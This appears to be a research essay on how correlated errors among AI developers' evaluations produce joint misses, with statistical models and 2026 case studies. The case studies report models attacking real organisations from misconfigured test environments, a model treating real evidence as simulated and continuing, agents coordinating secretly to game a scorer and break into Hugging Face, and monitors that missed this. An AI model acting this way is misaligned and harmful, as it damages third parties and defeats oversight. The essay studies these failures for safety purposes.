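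Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take an action that would affect everybody. Each wants to act only if it would do more good than harm, but any of them can misjudge it. One person is enough to carry out the action, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. As the group grows, so does the chance that someone mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In 1859, for instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and a grazier, Thomas Austin, did. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

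This is the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when nobody is selfish or generally optimistic. In the model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to make the estimate too low as too high. The errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. That assumption probably doesn't hold for developers that share benchmarks and outside testers.

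### Five developers and a harmful release

Suppose five developers have built similar models, and the true value of releasing any one of them is −1, where zero means that benefits and harms balance. Each developer estimates this value with an error that is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and releases its model if the estimate is above zero. A developer therefore releases by mistake only if its error is more than +1, which has a probability of 0.16.

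If the errors are independent, all five developers hold back with a probability of 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so at least one releases with a probability of 0.58. All five release with a probability of 0.16⁵, or 0.0001. If the errors are identical, perhaps because all five rely on exactly the same evidence, either everyone releases or nobody does, so the probability that at least one releases and the probability that all five release are both 0.16.

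If the shared tests omit a dangerous skill and this adds 0.5 to every developer's estimate, a further error of +0.5 is enough for a mistaken release. The table shows the results with and without this bias. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each developer's error comes from a source common to all five.

| Developers' errors | Shared bias | A given developer releases | At least one releases | All five release |
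|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | none | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| Identical | none | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Independent | +0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.003 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Identical | +0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Without the shared bias, an average of 0.8 developers out of five release by mistake, however correlated their errors are. Correlation alone makes it less likely that at least one developer releases by mistake and more likely that all five do. A shared bias makes both outcomes more likely because it raises each developer's chance of a mistake. If errors are independent, the bias makes it about 28 times as likely that all five release by mistake, although the chance remains small.

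Gaps in tests sometimes bias estimates the other way, making a model look more dangerous than it is. If the omission lowers every estimate by 0.5, the probability that at least one developer releases the harmful model is only 0.29. But the lower estimates would also hold back good models. A developer would release a model whose true value is +1 with a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.84.

Often nobody knows the direction of a gap's effect. If effects of +0.5 and −0.5 are equally likely, the chance that at least one developer releases is 0.57, almost the same as with no gap. The chance that all five release is 0.0014, 14 times as high as with no gap. A shared gap whose direction is unknown therefore works like correlation.

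Whether correlation is good or bad depends on the kind of harm. If one release is enough to cause the harm, for example because anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it, identical errors are better than independent ones, since they cut the chance of harm from 0.58 to 0.16. Identical errors are worse if the developers who judged correctly can limit the damage, by warning the public or supplying safeguards they have already built. The worst case is that all five make the mistake, because none of them would be looking for the danger.

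Correlation also weakens a remedy for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position could hold a majority vote and abide by the result. If errors are independent and there is no bias, the probability that a majority of the five developers would approve the harmful release is 0.03. If errors are identical instead, it rises to 0.16, the same as for a single developer. If errors are independent but the developers share the bias, it is 0.17. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

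### Why agreement is weak evidence

If five developers test similar models and all conclude that the models are safe to release, their agreement seems more convincing than one developer's opinion. How much more convincing it is depends on how correlated their errors are.

Suppose N judges have errors with the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N times that of a single judge. For n independent judges, it would be 1 ÷ n times. Setting the two equal gives

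effective number of judges = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five developers with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.4 they count as 1.9, and at 0.2 as 2.8. Adding more developers with the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.8.

The effective number describes how precise an average is and is not a literal count of opinions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives a direct ratio of variances only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. The number also doesn't measure how often a unanimous verdict is wrong, but the five developers can illustrate that. Suppose a release is equally likely to have a true value of +1 or −1, there is no shared bias, and all five developers approve it.

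| Developers' errors | Chance that a unanimously approved release is harmful |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 4,200 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1 in 40 |
| Identical | 1 in 6 |

If the developers' errors are identical, approval from all five provides no more evidence than approval from one. Even a correlation of 0.5 makes a unanimous mistake about 100 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. Agreement is still evidence at that correlation, but anyone who assumed independence would be far too confident.

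The formula for the effective number also doesn't account for bias. An omission that adds 0.5 to every estimate doesn't affect the correlation, because correlation measures only how errors vary together. Five developers could therefore have a correlation of zero and an effective number of five, and still all be biased in the same direction. Comparing their judgements with one another wouldn't reveal this bias, so someone would have to compare them with what the models can actually do.

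### Why two similar suites look complete

One way to look for gaps is to compare one developer's suite with another's. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If few of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch must have missed many of the fish in the lake.

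The standard estimate of a total multiplies the sizes of two samples and divides by the size of their overlap. Suppose there are 100 capabilities worth testing, and each of two suites covers 60. If the suites were independent, they would have about 36 capabilities in common, and the estimate would be 60 × 60 ÷ 36, or 100. Together they would cover 84 capabilities (60 + 60 − 36), so the estimate would correctly imply that 16 were missing.

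Now suppose both developers favour tasks that are cheap to run and easy to grade, and their suites have 55 capabilities in common. Together the suites cover 65 capabilities (60 + 60 − 55) and miss 35, more than twice as many as the independent suites missed. But the estimate of the total falls to 60 × 60 ÷ 55, or about 65, so the suites appear to miss almost nothing.

The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. If some fish avoid nets, both catches miss them, and the biologist underestimates the population. Capabilities that a program can't grade are like those fish, and more suites of the same kind would miss them too. A large overlap between suites could therefore mean that testing is thorough or that the suites share a large gap. To find out which, researchers need a list of capabilities that doesn't come from the suites, such as the lists of mental functions and work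 activities that some auditors have used.

### Separate programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence experimentally. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer accepts the answer that most versions give. This makes a system far more reliable if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those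 of a program they had tested extensively.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases. About half of the faults found occurred in more than one version, and in a preliminary analysis all of these shared faults involved versions from both universities.

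One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the chosen point is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The programmers hadn't copied one another, and the specification hadn't caused the mistake.

Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so different people go wrong in the same place. Or testing may remove mostly the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, which reflect misconceptions that are difficult to detect. Something similar could happen with AI models. If developers fix the problems their tests find, the remaining ones will tend to be those the tests miss, and developers with the same tests will be left with the same problems.

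In the experiment, adding a second version helped, but much less than the theory had predicted. The published failure counts imply that a typical version failed about 700 times in a million, while a typical pair failed together about 13 times in a million. A second version therefore made failure about 54 times less likely. If failures had been independent, it would have made failure about 1,900 times less likely.

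The result comes from one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson state that it may not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The question has become practical again because language models have made code easier to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of the same program.

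Engineers call such events common-cause failures. Suppose a power plant has three backup pumps, each of which fails on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands. In the beta-factor model, the simplest standard one, a fixed share of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable all the pumps at once, such as a design fault or a maintenance mistake. If that share is 10%, all three fail together about once in 1,000 demands, or roughly 1,000 times as often.

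Under the same model, if a common cause lay behind a tenth of each of the five developers' mistaken releases, all five would release with a probability of about 0.016, roughly 160 times the figure for independent errors. A small shared cause can therefore account for nearly all the joint failures, even if most individual mistakes have nothing to do with it. For this reason, analysts assessing risk at nuclear plants look for what the backup systems have in common, including their design, maintenance and surroundings. The equivalents for AI developers would be a benchmark, an outside tester or an automatic grader that several of them use.

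### Language models that make the same mistakes

Errors also coincide in language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

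Two models' wrong answers matched somewhat more often if the models came from the same company, but accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even across companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two accurate models that correctly answer a mismarked question appear to share an error. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, which would lead models to the same mistakes. But even if both explanations hold, the models' answers are not independent.

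Models that make similar errors are less reliable judges of each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. Many benchmarks now use a model to grade answers, so developers that choose similar graders may overlook the same faults in their own models.

A common remedy is a panel of judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine judges were wrong 51 times. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent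 judges of the same quality.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel of ten judges, and changing neither the model family nor the prompt style removed the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for products in online shops. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. The table compares the three panels.

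| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any of its members. In Kohli's study, the panel did no better than its best judge on one dataset and worse on the other two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models also did worse than the best single model, with 84.3% of questions right against 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

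These studies measure how models answer questions, not how companies judge danger. Developers also have staff, private tests and outside advisers, so their errors may be less correlated than those of their models. But the studies do show that judges' errors can still be correlated when different companies are behind them.

### Objections to the comparison

Developers share findings as well as gaps. They publish system cards and can learn from one another, which should reduce mistakes. Correlation alone is a poor measure of danger because sharing information can make errors more correlated but less likely. If the five developers pooled their estimates and all acted on the average, their errors would be identical. But the average of five estimates with independent errors is much more precise than a single estimate, so the probability that they would release the harmful model would be only 0.013.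 If all five relied on one ordinary estimate, their errors would be just as correlated, but the probability would be 0.16.

But pooling can't remove a shared bias. With the bias of +0.5, the pooled probability of release rises to 0.13. If the bias is larger than the harm, pooling makes a harmful release more likely. Suppose the omission adds 1.2 to every estimate, so that a release with a true value of −1 appears to be worth +0.2 on average. The probability of release would be 0.58 for a single developer, 0.67 for five who pooled their estimates, and 0.98 for 100 who did so. More estimates with the same bias would make them more certain of the wrong answer. Sharing results can reveal the omitted harm only if someone has run a test that could detect it.

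Developers also have different thresholds, so they may decide differently even when they make the same error. Suppose five developers make identical errors, but their release thresholds are evenly spaced from −0.5 to +0.5 instead of all being zero. The chance that all five release the harmful model falls from 0.16 to 0.07, because the error must be large enough to mislead even the strictest developer. But the chance that at least one releases it rises from 0.16 to 0.31, because a smaller error is enough to mislead the most lenient. Different thresholds also reduce joint mistakes less when companies judge risk relative to their competitors' releases, as some do, because one mistaken release could then make the next more likely.

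The example also has all five developers decide at once. In reality, one usually releases first, and if its model causes visible harm, the others can hold back theirs. This makes a joint mistake less likely when the harm appears quickly, but gives little protection when the harm takes months to appear. It also assumes that every developer cares only about the common good. Companies earn money from releases, which may bias all of them towards releasing even if their tests are perfect.

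The most serious objection is that nobody has measured the correlation between developers' judgements or the size of any shared bias, so the values of 0.5 and 0.8 are only illustrations. Measuring the correlation would require many comparable release decisions whose consequences later became clear, and far too few exist. With a correlation of 0.5 and no shared bias, all five developers would wrongly release in only about one in 67 harmful cases, so even a long record might contain no joint mistake.

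Software engineers have the same difficulty with systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at such high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak for it to be taken as an axiom. Likewise, a short record without joint mistakes would not show that AI developers' errors are independent, and a few joint mistakes would not be enough to estimate the correlation with any precision.

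## Have developers in fact missed the same things at the same time?

The record of 2025 and 2026 is too short to show how correlated developers' errors are, but it may show whether a joint miss has ever happened. To count as a joint miss, a case should involve at least two developers that misjudged the same capability or behaviour, and none of their suites should have measured it. The developers should also have discovered the mistake late, either after a decision that depended on their judgement or after harm outside the company.

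These conditions exclude some cases that look like joint misses. If a forecast proves wrong but ordinary tests catch the change, the suites have worked. If two developers both know that a test is saturated and take precautions, their suites share a gap, but the developers haven't missed anything. Three episodes from 2026 come closest to meeting the conditions.

### Cyber ability that outran the forecasts

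In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the newer figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time within AISI's usual token limit. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a new, faster trend.

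Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the expected growth of a time horizon over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. A company that planned its safeguards around the slower rate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the faster one.

The episode involves two developers and one capability, but it fails the third condition because both companies' suites included cyber tests. AISI also found the acceleration by testing new models, so the tests worked as intended. AISI's wrong forecast doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI misjudged their own models. Either company may have seen the jump in its own results before AISI did. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the companies' internal expectations from late 2025 with their later scores.

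### One testing company, three developers

The second episode began on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its own records for similar incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest was in April. All six took place in test environments run by Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench. Claude had to find a hidden flag on a fictional network, and its instructions said it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed.

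The first search had missed a set of transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported a seventh run, from January, which it had found in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. The table combines its two reports.

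| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | broke into other organisations' systems | treated them as part of the exercise, but tried several times to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | reached a company database with several hundred rows of live data | recognised the company as real and continued |
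| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | concluded that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | broke into a company's online application | eventually recognised the target as real and stopped |

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report by publication, and neither had detected the intrusion.

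Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI had disclosed its case on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery, and that case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's case to the same fault that Anthropic had described.

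Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the testing company's account. One of its scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's sensitive data. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name without realising that it matched a real, little-known web domain. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few, models found the real site and attacked it.

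Irregular says it took so long to notice the incidents partly because it typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run thousands of simulations. The incidents also occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity.

Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, but the three incidents in Anthropic's July report each came from a different one. Irregular also thinks the main incident shows nothing notable about the abilities or behaviour of any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could easily have broken in. That is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked a real company.

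The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", not four independent failures by models. That description fits the open internet connection well, because one company's mistake exposed several developers at once. But this was a failure of containment, which the companies could have prevented by sealing the environments properly, without testing the models for anything new.

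### The behaviour that the tests did not score

The incidents also exposed a gap in the tests. Capture-the-flag scoring doesn't penalize damage done on the way to the flag, and in Anthropic's four incidents the instructions hadn't specified which systems were off limits. To find out whether a model will stop at the permitted limits, testers have to give it a task that it can't complete within them.

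Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have tested this directly. Anthropic acknowledges that it "had never tested" a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, but OpenAI created it only after the incident. Both companies therefore learned about the behaviour from real break-ins. Of the three episodes, this comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Meta's case may belong here too, but there is too little public information to show what its suite covered.

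At first, Anthropic didn't regard its incidents as evidence of a gap in its tests of behaviour. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. On this reading, Claude had done what the exercise asked because it had false information about where it was. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three in that report, had stopped on its own.

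By September, Anthropic had changed its mind on both points. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen moments in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop also turned out to be partly luck. When the researchers restarted it from the moment it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

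Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. If the July explanation had been right, better containment would have been enough, but the September explanation means that Anthropic's pre-release tests missed something they should have caught.

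### What a test would have found

Anthropic has since built the two missing tests, and their results indicate roughly what earlier testing would have shown. In one, an AI auditor simulates a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. The test records whether the model does something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The other gives the model an ordinary software task that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in.

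| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out so clearly in the first column that such a test would probably have alarmed Anthropic before the model's release. The percentages are less trustworthy, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in normal use. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation might be more careful in reality, although Mythos 5's real incident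 is a reason to doubt that.

The gap seems to have affected a decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that could not be completed legitimately, where the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests at the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

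Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a version of the model on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. A test of this kind might have changed the original choice, though Anthropic would still have had to weigh the result against usability.

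Anthropic's automatic monitoring had a related weakness. One of its monitors, another Claude model called Opus 4.8, was a poor check on Mythos 5's error because it tended to make the same error, like the AI judges that accept each other's mistakes. When Anthropic ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. Once the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

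The developers had some indication that their models might behave like this. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder cases, including one in which Mythos Preview searched for users' login details. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was also running simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour by agents, using models from six developers.

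Anthropic missed how serious the behaviour could become during a long and frustrating hacking task. Its incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work per run. It tested hacking skill and behaviour separately, but had no adequate test of behaviour during a difficult hack. This resembles the gap that arises when developers test skills one at a time.

The problem also occurred outside Irregular's environments. Anthropic mentions a separate incident that AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, and the new hacking exercise reproduces that behaviour too. In September, Anthropic had not yet analysed that incident.

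### Agents acting together

The attack on Hugging Face also involved a large number of agents that could communicate, and benchmarks rarely test how agents behave in that situation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

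In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, to get passing scores on tasks they could not solve. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together they achieved things none could have done alone. A few agents refused to take part after reading the messages.

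Faulty tasks played a large part in this. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. An impossible task therefore lowers the highest score a benchmark allows and can also push a persistent model towards cheating. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they kept cheating because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained the answer.

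METR's access was unusually good but had limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR investigated and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from a few items it notes. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. The reported number of agents is probably about right, but finer classifications of what they were doing are less certain.

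Probably neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had tested for this kind of coordination. OpenAI trains some models to work together using an official tool, but here agents with unrelated tasks found one another without it. In its technical report, OpenAI promises more evaluations of interactions between agents, and Anthropic is adding settings with several agents to its own audits. These plans suggest that coverage was limited at both companies, though they don't prove it was absent.

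The episode still doesn't show developers missing the same thing at the same time, because only one developer is known to have had the problem. OpenAI calls the episode the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a model worked alone.

Anthropic also tried a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack on eight of its released models, and none of them carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. The simulation tested one model at a time, though the model could find notes supposedly left by other agents. The result is some evidence that Anthropic's models don't readily follow a bad example, but it doesn't show what a thousand of them would do together.

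OpenAI's slow discovery also had causes that a better benchmark would not have removed. OpenAI's report gives the sequence:

- On 12 May, an agent left the first message for other agents during a training run.
- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages. Those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped.
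- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the internal service crash, OpenAI took it offline. It resumed cyber tests two days later.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

People inside the company had therefore seen early signs, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how important the messages were. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A new benchmark wouldn't have corrected either failure.

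### Why a shared gap need not become a joint miss

Biology is the clearest counterexample. When Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025, both knew that their tests couldn't establish how dangerous their models were in this area. This shared gap may have made them too cautious, but it didn't lead them to overlook the risk.

Developers can also warn one another. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its search, which found the first three incidents within a day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By 7 August, the public also knew about the cases at OpenAI and Meta. Irregular says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement, and it could disable the faulty scenario for every customer at once. Sharing a tester spread the problem to several developers but also made it easier to trace and correct.

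This protection is limited because the warning came only after models had broken into real systems, and it depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish an embarrassing incident. Anthropic could use the warning because the relevant records existed and it knew what to look for. A developer that hears about a competitor's mistake can't find the same capability in its own records if none of its tests has ever brought it out.

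These cases can't show how often developers miss the same thing. Researchers are looking at them because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the gaps that caused no harm or that one developer's private tests caught in time. Discovery also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's first review found about one affected run in 23,500. A developer with the same rate but only 5,000 independent runs would have about an 81% chance of finding no incidents. Anthropic's runs weren't independent, since four of the six affected runs came from the same exercise, and this clustering makes finding none even more likely. A report of no incidents is therefore only weak evidence that a developer's models behave better, especially if the developer hasn't searched its records.

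## What would make developers' tests miss fewer of the same things?

Developers can reduce their errors by measuring something their suites leave out, or make their errors less alike by testing in different ways. In the five-developer example, it was far less likely that all five would release a harmful model if their errors were independent instead of identical, but more likely that at least one would. Varied testing alone therefore doesn't protect against a harm that a single release can cause. It helps prevent such a harm only if the developers learn that they disagree and someone acts on the disagreement.

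### Testers from outside

At a correlation of 0.8, the five developers counted as about 1.2 independent judges, and a sixth with equally correlated errors would hardly change that. An outside tester with errors just as large but unrelated to theirs would raise the number to about 2.2 if the outsider's opinion got nearly half the weight. Giving all six opinions equal weight would raise it to only about 1.6.

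Government institutes and non-profits use some methods of their own, such as AISI's Zero Energy range, but one problem affects every tester. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, gives an example from Apollo Research, which found that a Claude 4.6 model so often said it was being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its real behaviour. Another tester using a similar test would have had the same problem.

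Records of what models did during training and ordinary work inside the company are less prone to this problem, but outsiders rarely see them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often received only the finished model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

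### The promise of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

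OpenAI and Anthropic then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

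On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these four arrangements vary a great deal.

| Assessor and developer | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | six staff with employee-like access, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
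| SecureBio at Anthropic | the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | narrow | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models covertly work against their developer | six staff for four months | redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks with a handful of models | redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

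The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

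Two of OpenAI's assessments look directly for gaps. Transluce will review how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it is a retreat from the September promise. Goodfire's work, which he compares to a contractor's, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

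Deep access has already produced one disagreement with a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Readers can check only some of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

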